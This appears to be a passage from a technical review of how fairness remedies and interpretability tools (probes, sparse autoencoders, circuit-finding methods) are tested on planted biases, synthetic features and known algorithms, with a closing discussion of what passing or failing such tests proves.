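Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) built software for checking such remedies, described in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*. The user chooses or generates a dataset, injects bias into the training rows, picks a model and applies a remedy, and the software measures and plots the results. The test rows stay unbiased, so the user can see whether the remedy has undone the effects of the bias or only improved the metrics. In one demonstration, Akpinar and colleagues deleted a growing share of one group and applied a remedy that removes correlations between group membership and the other inputs. The remedy seemed to help more as the bias grew when it was measured on the biased data, but accuracy on the unbiased data barely improved.

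They then tested Blum and Stangl's theorem with three inputs and a different linear rule for each group. Group B made up 20% of the population, and 40% of the labels disagreed with the best classifier. For these values, the left side of the theorem's condition is 0.08 + 0.12*β*, which is always positive, so equalized odds should work however many positive examples the tester deletes.

The constrained model agreed with the best classifier on 83.7% of test rows after training on 300 rows, 94.2% after 3,000 and 98.2% after 30,000, averaged over all levels of deletion and 50 repetitions. The theorem therefore held approximately, but only with a lot of data for such a small model, with seven parameters. With 3,000 rows, an ordinary model did better than the constrained one when Akpinar and colleagues had deleted 20% or less of the positive examples in B.

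Label noise made the task unusually hard. With 300 training rows, group B has about 60 members, and about 30 of them have positive labels. Deleting 90% of those leaves about three, which helps explain why the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only 64% of the group. A dataset with cleaner labels would probably need fewer rows.

More data did not help when the groups really differed. In one setting with 30,000 training rows, the best classifier selected 80% of A and 50% of B. Over 50 repetitions, the constrained model agreed with it on an average of 42.3% of B, which is worse than random guessing. A classifier's true positive rate depends on the share of the group it selects. With 40% noise, the best classifier's rate is 86% in A and 60% in B, so it violates equalized odds, which requires the rates to be equal.

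When Akpinar and colleagues set one of the three inputs to zero for every member of B in the training data, agreement fell to 63.5%, but this probably isn't a failure of the remedy. That input has by far the largest weight in B's rule (0.5, against −0.2 and 0.1). A model with the correct weights for the other two inputs but none for this one would agree with the full rule 63.4% of the time, so the constrained model did about as well as the remaining data allowed.

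### Checking how much bias the data contain

Gill and colleagues tested the discrimination measures on simulated data. They extended Friedman's function with two made-up pairs of groups, each with a known relationship to the label. They then trained a version of gradient-boosted trees and the explainable neural network, and selected everyone whose predicted probability was at least 60%.

To judge the ratios they reported, we need to know how large the disparity in the labels was. We can work it out from the published results for each group. If a model has accuracy *a*, selects a share *s* of the group and has a true positive rate of *t*, the share of positive labels in the group is

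$$b=\frac{a+s-1}{2t-1}$$

The results for the two models imply similar label rates, which is a useful check on the calculation.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Positive labels, protected group | About 32% | About 45% |
| Positive labels, comparison group | About 53% | About 54% |
| Ratio in the labels | About 0.6 | About 0.8 |
| Adverse impact ratio, trees | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Adverse impact ratio, neural network | 0.73 | 0.98 |

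For the first pair, both models fell below the four-fifths line, so the measure detected the planted disparity, although the models' decisions were less unequal than the labels. For the second pair, the neural network selected the two groups at nearly equal rates, and the trees selected the protected group at a slightly higher rate. A tester who expected a ratio of about 0.8 might wrongly record a miss, because the ratio describes the model's decisions rather than the labels. Group membership was not an input, so the models could reproduce the disparity only as far as the other inputs reflected it.

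The first pair also shows how a relative measure can mislead. The neural network wrongly rejected 35.7% of qualified people in the protected group and 31.4% in the comparison group, a ratio of 1.13. The trees wrongly rejected 40.1% and 37.8%, a ratio of 1.06. The trees look fairer by this ratio, but they rejected a larger share of qualified people in both groups. Gill and colleagues call the choice between the two models a policy question.

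### Picking the fairest of many models

Since many models can be about equally accurate, Gill and colleagues suggest training many of them and looking for one that discriminates less. Black, Gillis and Hall warn in *D-Hacking* (2024) that the chosen model may appear less discriminatory only by chance. The term alludes to p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks significant.

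Suppose 20 models all select 40% of one group and 30% of another, a true gap of 10 points. If a developer measures each model on a separate sample with 200 people per group, each measured gap will have a standard error of about 4.7 points. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will average about 1 point, although all the models are equally unfair. If the models share a test set, their errors are correlated and the smallest measured gap will average closer to 10 points.

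Black and colleagues trained four kinds of model to select men and women at equal rates, using ten random splits of each dataset. On mortgage data from Boston, logistic regression had an average gap in selection rates of 20.1 points, about twice that of the other three, but on one split its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. On German credit data, it again had the largest average gap, at 9.2 points, but on one split its gap was 0.8 points.

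Retesting the chosen model on fresh data from the same source would expose this kind of luck, but not the effect of a change in population. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on data from one part of Boston, where it had a gap of 8.7 points. In a different part, the gap was 30.6 points, but accuracy rose from 82% to 92%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have had no warning. Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance, document every analysis they run and test models on hypothetical populations. Simulated data are well suited to testing on hypothetical populations.

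### When nobody has the true labels

Real data have no clean copy of the labels to compare with. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) instead calculate the worst value a fairness measure could have if a given share of the labels were wrong or a given share of the population were missing. They examined 14 standard fairness datasets and found at least one such problem in each. Some labels measure the real outcome poorly, as when they record new convictions rather than new crimes. Other datasets leave people out, or a firm's own policies affect the outcome, as when a high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default.

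Demographic parity was the most robust measure and predictive parity the least. Wrong labels cannot affect demographic parity because it does not use labels, but missing people can. For a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on census income data, 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people were enough to produce the largest possible gap in the worst case.

Such small errors can have a large effect if they are concentrated in one group. If a group makes up 10% of a dataset and half its members have the label "unqualified", those members are 5% of all rows. Errors in 5% of the labels could then affect everyone who counts towards the group's false positive rate. Real errors are unlikely to be this concentrated, so these bounds show what is possible given the data, not what is probable.

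An experiment can show roughly how much bias there is in labels that come from real decisions. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used an audit study in which economists had sent about 40,000 fictitious résumés to real employers. The résumés were comparable except for the applicant's age. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones, so apart from chance, the gap must be due to age discrimination.

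Sariola and colleagues used this to repair the labels. They used a random forest to estimate each applicant's chance of a callback as a younger and as an older applicant. They then removed callbacks from the younger applicants who seemed to have benefited most from their age, and gave the same number to the older applicants who seemed to have lost most, until the callback rates were equal. On the full dataset, this would mean changing about 410 labels in each group, or 2% of the total.

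They next tested a common remedy, which deletes older applicants without a callback from the training data until the callback rates for older and younger applicants match. In the results below, a positive gap means the random forest had a higher false positive rate for younger applicants.

| Training data | Test labels | False positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 3.8 points |
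| Older applicants deleted | Original | −3.1 points |
| Older applicants deleted | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Labels repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

Measured on the original labels, the remedy seems to have overcorrected slightly and favoured older applicants, but the same model favours younger applicants when measured on the repaired labels. The difference between the two results grew when Sariola and colleagues planted a further bias by discarding résumés until 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers valued. For a neural network, the gap was then −11 points on the original labels and 27 on the repaired ones.

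These figures depend on how the labels were repaired. The audit shows the size of the overall gap, but not which individual decisions were wrong, or whether employers called back too many younger applicants or too few older ones. If every error was a missing callback for an older applicant, closing the gap would mean changing about 1,190 labels. The low gap in the last row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Sariola and colleagues repaired the training and test labels by the same method. They acknowledge that the true quality of the applicants is unknown and that the repair may introduce new biases.

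### Which definition of fairness applies

Suppose that in another pair of groups, 500 of 1,000 people in A and 400 of 1,000 in B are truly qualified. The label rates are the same as in the example where the tester switched 100 labels, so a tool that compares those rates will give the same result for both. Here, though, a model that selects exactly the qualified people satisfies equalized odds and has an adverse impact ratio of 0.80. Raising the ratio to 1.0 while still selecting 900 people would mean rejecting 50 qualified people in A and selecting 50 unqualified people in B.

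A simulation can show how many people each choice would affect, but not which choice is fair. Someone who thinks B has fewer qualified members because of worse schools may want equal selection rates, while someone who thinks an employer should judge only current ability may prefer equalized odds. The law can apply another standard. Gill and colleagues explain that under American rules on disparate impact, much depends on whether the firm could have used a similarly accurate model with a smaller disparity. The tester has to choose a definition before planting the bias, because whether a model passes can depend on the definition used.

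## Can tools that read a language model's internals recover known features?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a network to find out what it represents and how it computes its answers, whereas a fairness audit needs only a model's decisions. To test their tools, these researchers need either a network whose internals they already know or simulated numbers that resemble a network's internal values.

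A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations, 768 in a small model and several thousand in a large one. We can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers assume that a model represents a concept like "French" or "past tense" as a direction in this space, and that the further a point lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. They call these directions features.

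A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but a model may represent far more concepts than that by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is known as superposition. For example, three arrows at 120° to one another can represent three concepts in a two-dimensional plane. If only one concept is present at a time, its arrow still identifies it. Superposition works as long as most concepts are absent most of the time.

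### Probes and control tasks

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the activations. If a probe can distinguish nouns from verbs, the activations seem to contain that information, though a powerful probe could have learned the task by itself, for instance by memorising which words are nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with a variant of random labels. They gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The table shows results for ELMo, a 2018 language model.

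| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe was hardly better than the linear one at the real task but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes the word easier to identify.

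That explanation also reveals a weakness of the measure, because control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially for all three kinds of probe tested when a random model replaced the trained one. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the activations preserve word identity well. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) object that the control task is too unlike natural language, since a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it as well as possible. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents them as a baseline for probes.

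### Probes on random networks

Another baseline keeps the real labels and randomizes the network, as in the weight tests for heatmaps. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) name the problem after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of spots tested.

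Méloux and colleagues trained probes on a language model and on 100 copies with random weights, then calculated a p-value in the same way as Altmann and colleagues did with shuffled labels. They ran three experiments:

- Probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the language model BERT. They beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer could the test distinguish BERT from its random copies.
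- Probes had to identify parts of speech, again using BERT. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.
- Probes had to predict the latitude and longitude of named places using the small model Pythia-160m. The random copies kept the model's learned token embeddings, the activations that enter the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After passing through random layers, this fell to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers were clearly better than that.

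A probe can do well on a random network because the network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. The word "excellent" still produces a recognisable output, which the probe can learn to associate with good reviews. Comparing a trained network with a random one therefore measures what the trained layers add, which may be small even where the information is plentiful. Méloux and colleagues make this point about parts of speech. For sentiment, the gap between BERT and the random copies widened in later layers, so a larger experiment might have found a difference.

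### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concepts that its user thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for features without being told what they are. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, most of which are zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x* from them:

$$z=\sigma(W x+b),\qquad \hat x=\sum_j z_j\,d_j+c$$

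Here *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions *d*<sub>*j*</sub> are learned, and *σ* is a ReLU or a similar function. Each entry of *z* is called a latent. In the original design, training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many latents at once. If the model adds up a few features at a time, researchers hope that each *d*<sub>*j*</sub> will come to match one feature.

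Newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps the *k* largest latents for each token. BatchTopK keeps the largest ones across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs also train smaller, nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activations on their own.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so users judge SAEs by indirect measures. The most common is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures.

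### Recovering a planted dictionary

A tester who generates synthetic activations chooses their features. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features. They made each activation by picking about 20 features at random, giving each a random strength and adding them up. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data.

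For each planted feature, they found the most similar direction in the SAE's decoder. They scored recovery by the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 with any direction that BatchTopK learned. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it strictly limits how many directions it can use for each input, which leaves fewer other ways to reconstruct the data.

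In real models, some features are far more common than others. A second version reproduced this imbalance, with the most common features appearing in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%. A user could not have seen this difference from the explained variance alone.

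Almost all the features they found were common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE is trained to minimise reconstruction error, and learning the remaining features would reduce that error only slightly. TopK's result looks better when features are weighted by how often they are active, but that weighting doesn't suit a user who is looking for something rare, such as a sign of deception.

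### Are the synthetic data realistic?

Korznikov and colleagues' features are independent, whereas real concepts tend to occur together. They argue that most designs failed even in this simple setting, and that more structure would only make the task harder. But their data are also unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each direction has a neighbour with a cosine similarity of about 0.35, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

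Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more structured test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so the typical nearest neighbour has a similarity of only about 0.15. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, would have to hold a billion features to be equally crowded. An activation is made in four steps:

1. Decide which features are active, with some features more common than others and weak correlations between them.
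2. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. A specific feature (such as "golden retriever") can be active only if its parent ("dog") is, and two features with the same parent cannot both be active.
3. Give each active feature a random strength, scaled by the strength of its parent if it has one.
4. Add up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, and add a constant offset.

To score recovery, they pair each latent with a different planted feature to maximize total similarity, then average the similarities of the pairs. This prevents one latent from getting credit for several features. They also use the F1 score to check whether each latent is active at the right times. The score is high only if the latent is active for most occurrences of its feature and produces few false alarms.

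The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974. Matching Pursuit, a design that picks its latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features more tightly, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell. It was using accidental overlaps between the features to rebuild the activations.

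Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound. They argue that an SAE design that fails on it has little hope on real models, because the synthetic data are built to satisfy SAEs' assumption that activations are sums of a few directions. The argument is strong against anyone who blames the failures of SAEs only on features that are not really directions. It is weaker as a general prediction, because the synthetic data could be harder than real activations in some other way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how correlated they are or how deep their hierarchy is, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

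The SAEs in the benchmark also have only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so they tend to blend several features into one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this shortage realistic and want designs that can cope with it. Their main evidence for realism is that the benchmark reproduces patterns from real models. On language models, as in the benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but reconstruct poorly, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but have poor latents.

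Synthetic data can also lead to accurate predictions about real models when the question is narrow. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to know why some SAEs have many dead latents, which are never active on any input. They suspected activations whose average lies far from zero compared with how much they vary. If *γ* is the ratio of the two, the share of latents that can never rise above zero at the start of training should be

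$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution and 4.26 applies to a sample of 100,000 activations. The formula gives almost none when *γ* is 1 and 39% when it is 15. It closely matched the results on synthetic activations, and across 454 layers of real language, vision and biology models, *γ* had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of these latents. Subtracting the average from the activations also worked as predicted. In AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure, it cut the share of all latents that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

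### SAEs on random transformers

For real activations, where there is no list of true features, a random network can again serve as the baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. (Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models.)

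They judged the latents by automated interpretability. A language model reads passages in which a latent is active and describes what the passages have in common. It then uses that description to judge whether the marked words in other passages activate the latent. If it does well, the latent counts as interpretable.

For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. In a control where every token got fresh random numbers each time it appeared, the scores were close to chance. The scores therefore depend on some structure in the activations, but that structure does not have to come from training.

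Latents in random networks tended to be active on only one or a few tokens, while the later layers of trained networks had latents that responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts. A latent that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and gets a high score, although it reveals nothing the model has learned.

The same reasoning may explain why SAEs work on random networks. If each input is already a sum of a few directions, *x* = *Dz*, then multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which is still a sum of a few directions. Heap and colleagues showed with toy data that a random network can preserve this structure and may strengthen it. An SAE that finds single-word features in a random network may therefore be describing the network correctly.

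Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs have learned something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, other interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accepted the result but thought the scoring procedure partly explained it.

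### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomized parts of the SAE. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three handicapped versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions *d*<sub>*j*</sub> stay at random values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
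- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent stay random. The SAE can learn only the thresholds and the decoder.

They reasoned that if the usual scores measure whether an SAE has found real features, trained SAEs should score much higher than the handicapped versions. In their main results, the trained SAEs scored only slightly higher on interpretability (0.90 against 0.87) and probing (0.72 against 0.69), and slightly lower on editing (0.72 against 0.73).

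The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latent most closely related to a concept. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing latents changes one fact and nothing else. For example, the tester replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5.

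The headline figures come from different deliberately weakened versions of the SAE, and no single version matched the trained SAE on every measure. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
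| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE on probing, but at editing it was not much better than doing nothing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at editing, but its probe made nearly twice as many errors when using five latents. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

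The soft-frozen decoder can also move far enough from its random start to partly match real features. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that starting point. The best of 73,728 random directions, the number in these SAEs, would typically reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the soft-frozen directions have practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough to score well. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to about 0.3. The editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, so partial matches probably don't fully explain the results.

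Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The version with a frozen encoder is therefore a fairer baseline for these scores than the two versions with a restricted decoder, whose encoders could still learn. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder version's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE's average score was 0.90.

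The editing test had another problem on the other two layers, where even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One handicapped SAE on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it still scored 0.485. The scores on these layers are similar mainly because the edits had little effect for any of the SAEs.

The experiment shows that a good score on one of these measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found real features. It does not show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three handicapped versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap between the new design and each version on every measure.

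### Do the standard scores track true recovery?

With synthetic features, researchers can test the scores as well as the SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and compared how well each one recovered the planted features with its results on three scores from SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE tests. He also included a perfect SAE, whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most common planted features.

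One score was probing. Another, targeted probe perturbation, deletes the latents most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms a probe for that class more than probes for other classes. The third, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on misleading data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, then deletes the latents tied to the misleading clue and measures how much of the bias disappears. The table shows each score's rank correlation with true recovery, by number of latents used or deleted (1, 4 or 16 for probing, and 10, 100 or 500 for the other two).

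| Score | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for a single planted feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for a combination of planted features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing tracked true recovery reasonably well. However, almost every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features when the probe could use 16 latents, so the easier tasks could not distinguish good SAEs from better ones. The other two scores were unreliable. With 10 latents deleted, a standard setting, targeted probe perturbation was unrelated to recovery, and spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma-2-2B, with 500 latents deleted, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin advises against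 using either score.

He also ran each test five times on the same SAE to measure its noise. For standard probing with one latent, two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in Korznikov and colleagues' headline result is smaller than that, although they averaged three runs, which reduces noise. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and can detect differences as small as 0.004. Repeating the comparison with this version would show more clearly how much better the trained SAEs do.

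Chanin could not check automated interpretability or editing this way, because the planted features have no text or facts attached to them. Those are two of the measures on which random parts did well, so it remains unclear how well they measure true recovery.

### Transformers with a known algorithm

Researchers use SAEs to look for what a model represents, and other tools to look for circuits, the small sets of connected parts that carry out a particular task. To test the circuit tools, they need a network whose algorithm they know.

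Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting transformer has a known answer but may look nothing like a trained one, as is also true of the hand-built networks for testing attribution methods.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained 86 transformers to follow known algorithms. Suppose an algorithm counts the brackets in a text and then checks whether the count is even. The tester assigns each step to a part of the network. During training, the tester runs the network on two texts and copies the activations of the "counting" part from one run into the other. The network is trained to give the answer the algorithm would give with the swapped count. The training also stops parts with no assigned step from affecting the output.

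Gupta and colleagues used these networks to compare circuit-finding tools. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter, was substantially better at finding the true circuit than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts or connections to keep. They found no statistically significant difference between ACDC and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection. They argue, much as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do for SAEs, that tools that cannot find the circuits in these networks will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

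Each network in InterpBench has one correct circuit, but an ordinary network may have several ways of doing the same thing. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in which two parts, *A* and *B*, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Switching off either part alone changes nothing, because the other still gives the right answer. A tool that looks for the smallest set of parts that preserves the output could report *A* or *B*, and neither answer would be complete.

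More deletions of this kind cannot identify the correct circuit, but setting the value of each part can. If the input is 0 and the tester sets *A* to 1, the output becomes 1, which would not happen if *B* were the whole circuit. Setting *B* to 1 instead rules out *A* as the whole circuit in the same way, so only the circuit containing both parts fits all the results. In a large network, though, the tester does not know in advance which parts duplicate each other or which interventions would reveal the duplication.

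## What does passing or failing such a test prove?

In a test with a known answer, the tester wants a verdict on the tool, but the result also depends on other things. The reasoning has four premises:

1. The tool is sound, so its output means what the tester takes it to mean.
2. The model learned what the tester planted.
3. The score is valid, so it is high when the tool's output matches the right answer and low when it doesn't.
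4. The code is right, from the data generator to the scoring program.

If all four premises are true, the tool should recover the answer, apart from bad luck in the sample. If it doesn't, at least one premise is false, but we can't tell which one from the failure alone. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem problem.

Suppose a tester is 80% confident that the tool is sound, 80% confident that the model learned the signal, and 95% confident in each of the other two premises. If the premises are independent and any false one makes the test fail, the test will fail 42% of the time, and the tool will be unsound in just under half of those failures (47%). If the tester then confirms that the model learned the signal, the probability that the tool is unsound rises to 72%. If the tester also confirms the premises about the score and the code, the tool must be unsound.

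### Finding the false premise

The tester can find the fault by replacing one part of the test at a time.

| Part | Replacement | What would reveal a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The formula itself, or a network with hand-set weights | The tool now succeeds, so the trained model was probably at fault |
| Tool's output | The correct answer | The score is still low, so the score is invalid |
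| Program | A second program, or a case simple enough to work out by hand | The results differ, so one of the calculations is wrong |

When a tool fails a test, the model is often the hardest cause to rule out. Akhavan Rahnama sorts tests of local explanations into five types and argues that only one, comparison with models simple enough for people to read, avoids the blame problem. In one of his examples, LIME correctly gives a high score to a bird's body, but when the tester covers the body, the network still predicts "bird". The tester would mark LIME down, even though the error came from the network's unreliable prediction on an unnatural image.

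A network can also predict well without using everything the tester planted, as in AttributionLab. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes this problem in networks that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms joined by bonds. Testers plant a small pattern in a random graph and check whether an explanation tool finds it. If pattern A marks one class and pattern B the other, the network can detect only B and assign every graph without B to A's class. No tool can then find A in the network's reasoning, because the network doesn't use A.

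A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the inputs that a tool rates highest, retrains the model and measures how far its accuracy falls. Many popular attribution methods did no better than random scores on this test. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) traced this well-known failure to how ROAR chooses which inputs to delete. It deletes those with the highest positive scores first, so inputs with strongly negative scores remain, and the retrained network can learn from them. These inputs are often informative. For example, a feature shared by two classes may count against one because it is stronger evidence for the other. In one example, Cai and colleagues deleted inputs by the absolute size of their scores instead, and accuracy fell 6% below the level for random deletion, as it should for a good explanation.

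### Why a pass proves less

A pass does not prove the four premises in the way that a failure refutes at least one of them, because an unsound tool can also pass. How much a pass should raise a tester's confidence follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unsound})}$$

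The table assumes that the tester starts from even odds, that the other three premises are true, and that sound tools pass 95% of the time.

| Share of unsound tools that pass | Confidence in the tool after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% |

If sound tools rarely fail a test, a failure is strong evidence that the tool is unsound. A pass is strong evidence that the tool is sound only if unsound tools rarely pass. A demanding test meets both conditions.

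In a good test, sound and unsound tools should give different answers. The formula *y* = *x*₁ with two inputs is an easy test. Random scores rank the right input first half the time, and a crude tool that only correlates each input with the label always ranks it first. Hall's formula with ten inputs is harder. Random scores put the right four inputs on top once in 210 tries on average. The crude tool does no better when the inputs are standard normal, because none of the four is then correlated with the label.

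The early graph tests were too easy. Chaszczewicz reports that simple baselines almost always beat the specialised tools on them. One such baseline was PageRank, which measures how well connected each point in the graph is and ignores the neural network being explained.

A tester can estimate how often unsound tools pass by running the test on tools known to be bad, such as random scores, an edge detector or a real tool applied to an untrained model. If none of 20 such tools passes, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, and at that rate a pass would raise confidence only to 87%. The estimate also depends on which bad tools the tester chooses. For example, testing random scores shows little about a tool whose likely fault is confusing correlated inputs.

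A stricter pass mark makes a pass stronger evidence that a tool is sound, but makes a failure weaker evidence that it is unsound. For example, if 70% of sound tools and 2% of unsound ones reach the mark, someone who starts out 50% confident that a tool is sound should be 97% confident after a pass, and still 23% confident after a failure.

Repeating a weak test can give stronger evidence. If the results were independent, five passes on the test that 60% of unsound tools pass would raise confidence that a tool is sound to 91%. But repeating the test on fresh data from the same formula rules out only a lucky sample. An unsound tool that passes because the formula happens to suit it will probably pass all five times, so the tester needs to vary the formula as well as the sample.

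### Proofs and sampled cases

Another way to establish soundness is to prove that a tool's output has a stated meaning for every model of a certain kind. For example, if a model adds up a separate curve for each input, the version of SHAP that treats inputs as independent scores each input as exactly the height of its curve at the current value, minus the curve's average. This proof covers infinitely many models, including ones no tester would think to try. It does not cover models with interactions between inputs, or show that the software calculates the score correctly. Good results on sampled cases can be evidence about the software and about models that no proof covers, but only for cases like those in the sample.

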